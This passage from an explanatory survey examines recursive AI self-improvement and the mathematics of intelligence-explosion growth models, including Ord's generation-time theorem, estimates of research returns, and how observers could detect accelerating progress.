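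Other projects change the evidence agents use for each edit. In the Darwin machine, an agent usually responds to one failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that compare their results across several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains.

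*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3%. The systems use different language models, so the scores do not show how much of the gain comes from better self-improvement.

### Testing whether the improver gets better

An agent may correct a single answer, keep a new tool that helps with later tasks, or become better at making tools. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases like the third. A higher final score is not enough to tell whether an agent has become better at making tools or has only kept a useful one.

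Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a swap test that can separate the two. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers equal budgets to work on identical copies of a starting system, then compare the results. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and claimed a better improver. Only four included this test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three, and the fourth had mixed results.

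One of the three was MetaRSI, in which the original improver added 4.9 points to the starting system and the updated one added 7.2. A swap test comes close to measuring G, Chalmers's capacity for building systems with more of the same capacity. But one successful test shows only one gain in G, so researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations to show that the gains compound.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the Darwin machine with a version in which the first agent made all the changes, and that version's progress soon tapered off. This is evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. They did not run a swap test, so the result does not show that a later agent would improve the same starting system more than an earlier one would.

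Accepted changes are not, by themselves, good evidence that a system has improved. If a system tries 99 changes that don't help and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four on average through random variation alone, according to Chen and colleagues. Testing the system on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes reveals this error.

Moser and colleagues showed that a time limit can cause a different error. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, all of which passed the test, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only 5 tasks instead of 10. Occasional checks with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

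### Self-reference as a threshold

Many self-improving systems stop gaining after a few rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that this is because the systems lack a sufficiently complete description of themselves. The idea comes from von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine contains a blueprint of itself, which it uses to build a new machine and then copies into that machine.

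The mathematics relies on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene proved that, for any computable procedure that turns one program text into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A program can therefore obtain and use its own complete text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified successor.

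In one formal model, a program that rewrites itself can provably reach any other program in a finite number of rewrites, given suitable rules for making changes. There is also a proof that a self-contained program that can direct itself to any chosen program must contain a description of its whole body and a way to interpret that description. The larger claim that self-improvement degrades below this threshold and can be sustained at or above it remains a conjecture.

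The theorems give the conjecture limited support. A program that can rewrite itself into any other program can become worse as well as better. A complete self-description does not guarantee improvement either, since a short program can print its own text and then alter it at random.

An intelligence explosion may not need complete self-description. Human researchers build AI systems without a blueprint of their own brains, and an AI system could train a successor from scratch without being able to read its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no established evidence that current language models have the access to their weights that the construction requires. Lacking that access would limit direct self-rewriting but would not rule out building a better successor.

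### Speed, ceiling and the human level

Self-improvement can therefore be defined exactly, and in more than one way. For Schmidhuber, a rewrite is an improvement if it raises expected reward, and for Wang, if it shortens the path to a target program. These definitions are little help in predicting how fast capability would grow. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds however often a Gödel machine rewrites itself, and Wang counts steps without specifying how long each one takes.

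The models do not establish how far improvement can go, either. Wang's process stops when it reaches the best program in a finite set. A Gödel machine has no such built-in limit, but its task may impose one, as in Hutter's tic-tac-toe world.

Schmidhuber's and Wang's definitions include no measure of human performance, so they don't imply that a self-improving program will surpass the human level. A Gödel machine rewarded only for tic-tac-toe, for example, could improve itself without being more intelligent than a child. The Darwin machine was tested against agents that people had designed. Its best agent roughly matched the leading open-source one on SWE-bench and clearly beat another on Polyglot, but the tests didn't compare it with human programmers.

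## Growth equations that reach infinity in finite time

The formal models of self-improving programs define what counts as an improvement but don't predict how quickly improvements arrive. Growth equations relate the speed of improvement to the level already reached, without describing how a system improves itself. In these equations, a "singularity" means that the solution passes every finite level before some fixed date.

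Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calls growth to infinity in finite time a strong singularity. A weak singularity, in his terms, only requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. He prefers the strong definition because people disagree about which level counts as superhuman, and a quantity that grows to infinity passes any level they might choose. But he accepts that real machines cannot reach infinity, so a forecaster still has to say which levels they would pass before growth slowed.

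### A date for infinite population

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population figures with a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t), as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The fit put t*, the date when the population would become infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026.

A curve of this kind doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go, so the curve gives 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The actual population was about 7 billion in 2010 and a little over 8 billion when the predicted date arrived in 2026. The claim was precise enough for anyone to see that it was false, and this was clear before 2026 because population growth left the hyperbolic trend around 1970.

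In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the past million years, the growth rate of the world population had been roughly proportional to its size. More people produce more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. If the growth rate is cN, where N is the population, then dN/dt = cN², and the solution is a hyperbola like von Foerster's, so his curve was more than an arbitrary fit. Hyperbolic growth ended before the planet ran out of room, because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which broke the link between better technology and a larger population. An equation for AI could also fail because a link it assumes breaks, long before any physical limit matters.

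### Solving the equation

Recent work on AI mostly uses the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where A is capability, usually software efficiency, c sets the speed and ε measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^ε. This rate is constant if ε is zero, which makes growth exponential, and rises with A if ε is positive.

To solve the equation, we put everything that involves A on one side:

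A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt

Integrating from the starting level A₀ at time 0 to the level A at time t gives

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = ct

and therefore

A(t) = (A₀^(−ε) − εct)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the expression in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(εcA₀^ε)

Because the outer exponent is negative, A passes every finite level before t*. The initial growth rate is cA₀^ε, so t* is 1 divided by the product of ε and that rate. If capability initially grows at 50% a year, the singularity comes after 4 years for ε = 0.5, 20 years for ε = 0.1 and 200 years for ε = 0.01. If ε is negative, A still grows for ever, but more slowly than an exponential: with the square of time when ε = −½ and linearly when ε = −1.

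Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the total is four years, is the special case with ε = 1, c = ¼ and A₀ = 1. Its curve is 4/(4 − t), and the formula also gives t* = 4. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. This ratio is below 1 for any positive ε, so the total time is finite.

Kendiukhov's example for AI, which he offers only as an illustration, also has ε = 1. He measured AI by processor performance, which he took to double every 18 months, and assumed that the brain was 100 times as fast as the best computers. Growth is exponential for ten years, until machines match the brain. They then take over the design work, the growth rate becomes proportional to A, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. But he cites estimates of brain speed from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and the best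 computers at the time reached about 10¹⁷. On the lowest estimate, machines had already overtaken the brain, while on the highest the singularity is 42 years away.

### A test for any growth law

Growth might not follow a power of A at all. Ord gives a test that works for any law dA/dt = f(A) in which f is always positive. A small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

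t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges to a finite value, there is a finite-time singularity at t*. If it diverges, there is none.

The law f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, fails the test because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises very slowly but has no limit. A still eventually overtakes every exponential, because its relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. If x = log A, then dx/dt = x, so x grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, like 2^(2^t).

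The doubling times explain the difference between the two laws. Under the power law, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite. Under A log A, going from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ takes log((n+1)/n), which is roughly 1/n, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound. Kendiukhov obtains the same kind of growth when the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, and he notes that Kurzweil had published empirical estimates supporting it.

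A small change to a growth law can determine whether it has a singularity. Ord points out that raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in A(log A)^1.01, is enough to produce one. Laws with and without a singularity can also look alike at first. Suppose A starts at 1 and the growth rate is proportional either to A^0.39 or to 1 + 0.39 log A. After one doubling, the growth rate has risen by 31% under the first law and 27% under the second. Only the first has a singularity. The second takes about two and a half times as long for its growth rate to rise tenfold, which is a large practical difference, but telling the two laws apart over a single doubling would require very accurate measurements.

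### Results that need only an inequality

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives conditions that can be applied without knowing the exact growth law. In the notation used here, if dA/dt is always at least cA^(1+ε) for some positive ε, then A reaches infinity no later than 1/(εcA₀^ε). This is the date given by the power law, and anything that grows faster must reach infinity sooner. If dA/dt is never more than a fixed multiple of A, then A stays below some exponential and a finite-time singularity is impossible.

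Jafari and colleagues also call it a singularity when the speed of improvement becomes infinite but the level stays finite. A score on the universal intelligence measure never exceeds 1, so it could have a singularity of this kind but could not itself become infinite.

The paper offers its second theorem as a way for operators to rule out runaway growth. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and memory and network connections have limited capacity. If such limits keep dA/dt below a fixed ceiling, A can grow no faster than linearly. The paper therefore recommends power caps as a safety measure. But deriving a ceiling on dA/dt from a power cap requires an assumption about how much computation each unit of improvement takes, and better algorithms reduce that amount.

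A proposed test on real data is to plot the logarithm of dA/dt against the logarithm of A and measure the slope, which equals 1 + ε. If the speed of progress rises from 10 to 26 points a year while A doubles, the slope is log 2.6/log 2, or about 1.38. A slope above 1 is evidence of feedback that could produce a singularity, but it can't establish one, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every level of A and the data cover only the levels reached so far. World population, for example, would have passed this test until about 1970.

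### The law from the economics of research

A power law for AI can be derived from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to scale on research labour, or how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

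In this model, human researchers can sustain exponential growth only if their numbers keep rising. The growth rate of A is A^(−β)E^λ, which stays constant when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. The returns ratio r = λ/β is then the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, so researchers can estimate it from past data. If software efficiency grows by 40% a year while research effort grows by 20%, r is about 2.

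Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the model gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β. It has a finite-time singularity when λ > β, that is, when r > 1.

Doubling research effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r = 1.39, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.6, which supplies 2.6 times as much AI labour, so the next increase in research effort is larger than the initial doubling. If r = 0.8, the factor is only 1.7, and each successive increase is smaller than the last.

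Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI workforce might be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

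### From the estimates to a date

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r ≈ 1.39 and ε = 0.39. They take the starting pace from an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues convert this into an initial growth rate of (log 2)/4.5, or 0.154 per month. The formula gives t* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months after full automation.

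The value of t* depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means when growth is accelerating. In this calculation, the growth rate rises during the first doubling, so that doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, t* becomes 19.0 months.

Chan and colleagues use the second reading, but they calculate when progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, not when it would be infinite. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the growth rate has risen tenfold after about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months. The formula for the growth rate at time t, 1/(ε(t* − t)), gives the same answer. The rate has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of the time to t* has passed, and nine-tenths of 19.0 months is 17.1 months. At that rate, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

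Neither Chan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues predict infinite capability. Chan and colleagues treat the singularity as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Li and colleagues call their figures illustrations, not forecasts.

Ord still defends using such models. An exponential can describe the early growth of an animal population well even though the population later levels off. Similarly, a hyperbola might fit AI progress for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, A rises about 370-fold in the first 17 months, and the tenfold acceleration over that period is the claim worth testing.

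The calculation also assumes that progress is at today's pace when full automation begins. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the sudden supply of AI researchers would immediately make progress much faster. If the pace tripled at the start, every interval in the calculation, including t*, would be a third as long.

### How well the returns ratio is known

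Chan and colleagues obtained λ and β by averaging estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort. They measured the results of that effort using estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given performance had fallen.

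Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value under their model, is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of 1. With β fixed at 1.01 and the initial growth rate at 0.154 per month, the possible dates are far apart:

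| r | ε | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.27 | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 92 months |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 months |
| 2.09 | 1.10 | 6 months |
| 3.21 | 2.23 | 3 months |

The date depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r, so even an exact value of r would not fix it. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately with much accuracy. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, and they describe earlier estimates above 1 as unrealistic. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, then β is 0.72, ε is 0.28, and t* moves from about 17 months to 23.

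The estimates of r have known biases in both directions. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in language models, which were inspired by work on computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

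Economists have also checked Jones's model against data from economies that grew fairly steadily, by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research away from steady growth as future work.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds because it accounts for about that share of research spending. Research effort therefore grew at about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, just below the threshold.

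### When computing power stays fixed

A larger problem is that E = kA includes only labour. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips hardly changes. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. As Ho and Whitfill note, this divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. The highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

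The limit could be tighter still. If new ideas can be tested only in experiments close to the scale of the largest models, extra researchers without extra chips might contribute almost nothing, in which case no value of r would produce an explosion. Forethought suggests that better algorithms could ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, the limit would not ease.

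Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much their progress depends on budget size.

### Feedback through chips and money

AI could also increase computing power by improving chips or earning the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

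Two sectors can sustain explosive growth together even when neither could alone. As a simplified example, suppose AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and r is 0.6 in each sector. Doubling the labour in both eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and chip performance by the same factor. AI labour then rises 2.3-fold, which is more than the original doubling. In this model, growth explodes if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

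Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated but only 5% of research in other sectors was. Extra feedback from chips and money therefore weakens the argument from fixed computing power, although new chip factories take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues also considered research tasks that are hard to automate. If people have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, and the steps must happen in sequence, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast machines do the rest. If the human share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. They found that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

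Whether it will is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. They judge that, as of September 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

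## How delays, separate steps and chance change the result

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to find a better method, train a system that uses it and deploy that system before it can help with the next improvement. Ord kept the feedback loop but made each cycle take time. This makes a finite-time singularity much harder to produce, and some loops that reach infinity in the continuous equation never reach it when the delay is included.

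Every feedback loop has some delay. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but it can mislead when steps last months or years, as they can in AI research.

### Why rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec recalled his surprise that changing the exponent in the growth law from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. If dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one year.

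If the same feedback works in rounds of one year, each adding A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. This is faster than any exponential. But at the date when the smooth curve reaches infinity, the stepwise process has completed one round and reached 2. Capability stays finite at every later date too, because the process has completed only finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount.

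This argument still holds if the gains are larger, or if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year.

Growth can stay finite at every date even if the doubling time keeps halving. Suppose every round takes six months and squares the current level, A, so that A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The first round contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The average doubling time is six months in the first round, three in the second and one and a half in the third, and it keeps halving. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, halving doubling times led to infinity within four years. Here they do not, because each round contains twice as many doublings as the last and still takes six months.

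### The generation-time theorem

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. A(t) has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit.

These conditions are sufficient. Since the gains have no limit, A passes any given level after a finite number of rounds. Those rounds finish before the total time runs out, because later rounds still need some of it. A therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date.

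Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A cannot rise above its starting level plus that total.

Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. According to Ord, Moravec later found that speed need not double in every generation. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit.

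A surplus on one condition cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, which we can start at A = 1 with a first round of one month:

| | Length of the nth round | Effect of the nth round | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loop | 1/n months | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| Second loop | 1/n^1.01 months | Adds 1/n to A | Yes, after about 100.6 months |

The first loop raises A to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, in four rounds that take just over two months. But the sum of its generation times grows without limit. The second loop gains only about 2 points in the same two months and about 90 points in five years. Its generation times add up to a finite total, slightly more than 100 months, because the area under the curve 1/x^1.01 from 1 to infinity is 100. Its gains, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no limit.

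For almost all of those 100.6 months, the loop without a singularity is very far ahead of the loop with one. So whether a model has a singularity is a poor predictor of how much will change within any period that people can plan for.

The theorem also reveals a hidden assumption in continuous models. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues, for example, can reach a singularity within six years only because it lets improvements compound infinitely often in that time.

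### A delay inside the economists' equation

Li and colleagues put a fixed delay into the research model that economists use. An idea enlarges the AI workforce only after a deployment time D, so the labour available at time t depends on capability at time t − D:

dA/dt = A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the current level, A(t). If we define B = A^β, the factor A(t)^(1−β) cancels and leaves

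dB/dt = βk^λ × B(t − D)^r

During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start. These are finite, so B is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to every later period, so a finite-time singularity is impossible for any value of r.

Growth can still be extremely fast. When r exceeds 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement after 6.4 months and a trillionfold improvement after another 6.4.

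The delay matters most at the start. Without it, the equation with ε = 0.39 reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If we add a three-month delay and assume that capability was constant before the start, capability rises only about tenfold in that time.

### How short a round can become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of AI research can become arbitrarily short. Their length ranges from seconds to decades. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the code that surrounds a language model, in seconds. A better way to train the model takes months to put into effect, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same.

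Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a different result because its calculations include no minimum time. Its rough central estimate is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles (ε = 0.2). Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally capable system with half the computing power, and therefore in half the time, if they can spread the work over enough chips. This lowers ε to about 0.17, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

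Retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but a training run still takes 100 days. Capability reaches infinity after 16 months, or after 10 months if the first run takes 30 days. If new algorithms take effect immediately, it takes 5 months. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes developers will have gradually shortened their training runs as progress sped up.

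Forethought and Ord therefore disagree about engineering, and neither has made a mathematical error. Their positions are closer than they look, because a minimum training time might take effect only after enormous growth. Suppose a training run initially takes 13 weeks and can never take less than one. If training time halves with every six doublings of software efficiency, developers would reach the limit after about 22 doublings, when efficiency had risen nearly five-millionfold.

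There is little evidence about the minimum generation time. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. They add that developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its initial training, but they found no direct evidence on how far such methods can go. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

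### The phases Ord expects

If generation times do have a minimum, and each round improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at roughly the present pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
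4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round improves capability by 50%. If each round takes a year, capability grows by 50% a year. If the rounds shrink to a month, it grows about 130-fold a year and continues at that rate until it nears the ceiling. If each round added a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

The ceiling may be lower than the highest possible intelligence. Ord mentions that even the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. A system might also lack the data to learn certain skills. Anyone who assumes that an intelligence explosion would end in perfect rationality therefore needs a further argument.

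Ord warns against treating growth without a singularity as safe. Suppose human researchers alone would double capability every year, and AI makes the whole process ten times as fast. Capability then doubles about every five weeks and rises 1,024-fold in a year. The growth stays exponential throughout, but each year now contains a decade of progress, so safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.

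### Improvements that arrive at random

A fixed schedule of rounds leaves out chance. In a second model, without the deployment delay, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. Each improvement raises A by some percentage. The wait between improvements can be arbitrarily short, so a singularity is possible again.

Within this model, a singularity is certain if r exceeds 1 and impossible otherwise. Suppose every improvement raises A by 10% and ε is 0.39. Each improvement then shortens the average wait for the next one by about 3.6%. The first wait averages 0.62 months, and the average waits add up to about 17 months. Because this sum is finite, the total wait for infinitely many improvements is finite with probability 1. If r is 1 or less, the waits do not get shorter on average, and their total is infinite. Li and colleagues proved that the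 same threshold holds when the improvements vary randomly in size.

Chance affects the date, which becomes a probability distribution. Its width depends on the size of the improvements, as these figures from Li and colleagues show for r = 1.39 and ε = 0.39:

| Each improvement | Average time to the singularity | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
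| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles A | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies A by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, short and long waits for them largely cancel out, but if it consists of a few large ones, the first few waits decide most of the outcome. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, and Li and colleagues treat the size as a free parameter.

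As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left, whereas in many forecasts it shrinks faster. This is because after each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the original with every wait shortened by the same factor. If each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from 2.1 to 7.1 times it. The singularity is probably two to seven months away when doublings take a month on average, and two to seven weeks away when they take a week.

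If a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, then under this model it has to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The calculation in the table begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that waited for full automation would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

These figures are for a known value of ε. Li and colleagues also considered a spread of values for r that matches one of the published ranges, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity in the smooth equation is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. For long periods, doubling the period roughly halves the probability that the wait exceeds it. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount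 to the average wait, so the average is infinite even though the singularity is certain in these cases and will probably happen soon.

### How many improvements an observer has to see

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues worked out how soon an ideal observer could do so. The observer must decide whether improvements arrive at a constant rate (r = 1) or at a rate that has been rising since the record began. It sees every improvement and knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would raise that rate.

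With ε = 0.39, each 10% improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ = 0.39 × log 1.1 = 0.037. After k improvements, the average wait for the next one is shorter by a fraction of about kℓ. These random waits have a standard deviation equal to their average, so the difference is only about kℓ standard deviations, and a single wait is weak evidence of it.

The observer can combine the evidence from n waits by adding the squares of these differences, which gives about ℓ²n³/3. To limit false alarms and missed explosions to 5% each, the two hypotheses must be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart. Setting ℓ²n³/3 equal to 3.29² gives

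n = (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3) ≈ 3.19 / 0.111 ≈ 29

The formula is an approximation for small ℓ, and the exact minimum is 30 improvements. If growth is accelerating, the thirtieth arrives after 11.4 months on average, with about 5.6 months left. Smaller improvements give an earlier warning. If each adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them but sees the last after 6.6 months, with ten months left. If each doubles A, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months, with less than two months left.

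Real observers would need more improvements, for several reasons:

- They do not know the starting rate. Li and colleagues expect this to raise the number by about 59%, or from 29 to about 46, but they have not proved it.
- They do not know ℓ. No fixed number of observations is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because a sufficiently small one looks almost the same as steady progress.
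- They do not know when acceleration began. The 29 improvements all come from a process that accelerates from the first one.
- They would check repeatedly. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so they would need stronger evidence each time to keep the overall risk at 5%.

Real observers also cannot see ideas directly. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, grouped them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. An observer counting new ideas could defend 722, 719 or 372. OpenAI also measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human working day in mid-August 2026, but this measures activity, and some of that work may have contributed little to research. But real observers may also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's internal records, and the formula does not limit what they could learn from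 it.

### What measurements cannot settle

Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the improvements that have already arrived. If the arrival rate in Li and colleagues' model eventually stops rising, the probability of a singularity is 0 instead of 1, no matter how high the rate gets.

Suppose researchers have measured A up to 1,000 and found that its growth rate follows A^1.39. If the growth rate is only proportional to A from then on, there will be no singularity. Conversely, A might rise by a constant amount each year up to 1,000 and then grow at a rate that follows A², which leads to a singularity even though the measurements showed no acceleration. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

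Rising growth rates are not enough to produce a singularity at a finite date either. If capability A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A increases about 1,300-fold in a year but remains finite at every date.

Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence. He also recommends tracking how the strength of the feedback changes as A rises, and how far and how quickly generation times can fall. But generation times can be hard to interpret too. In Ord's pair of loops, the generation times at the hundredth round differ by less than 5%, yet only one loop's times add up to a finite total.

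## Whether a singularity depends on the scale used for intelligence

The growth equations are exact, but they treat capability as a measurable number. Ord points out that it is remarkably unclear what this number should represent. Researchers do not agree on how to rank AI systems, and even if they did, they would still have no agreed way to space them along a scale.

### Ranking systems and spacing them

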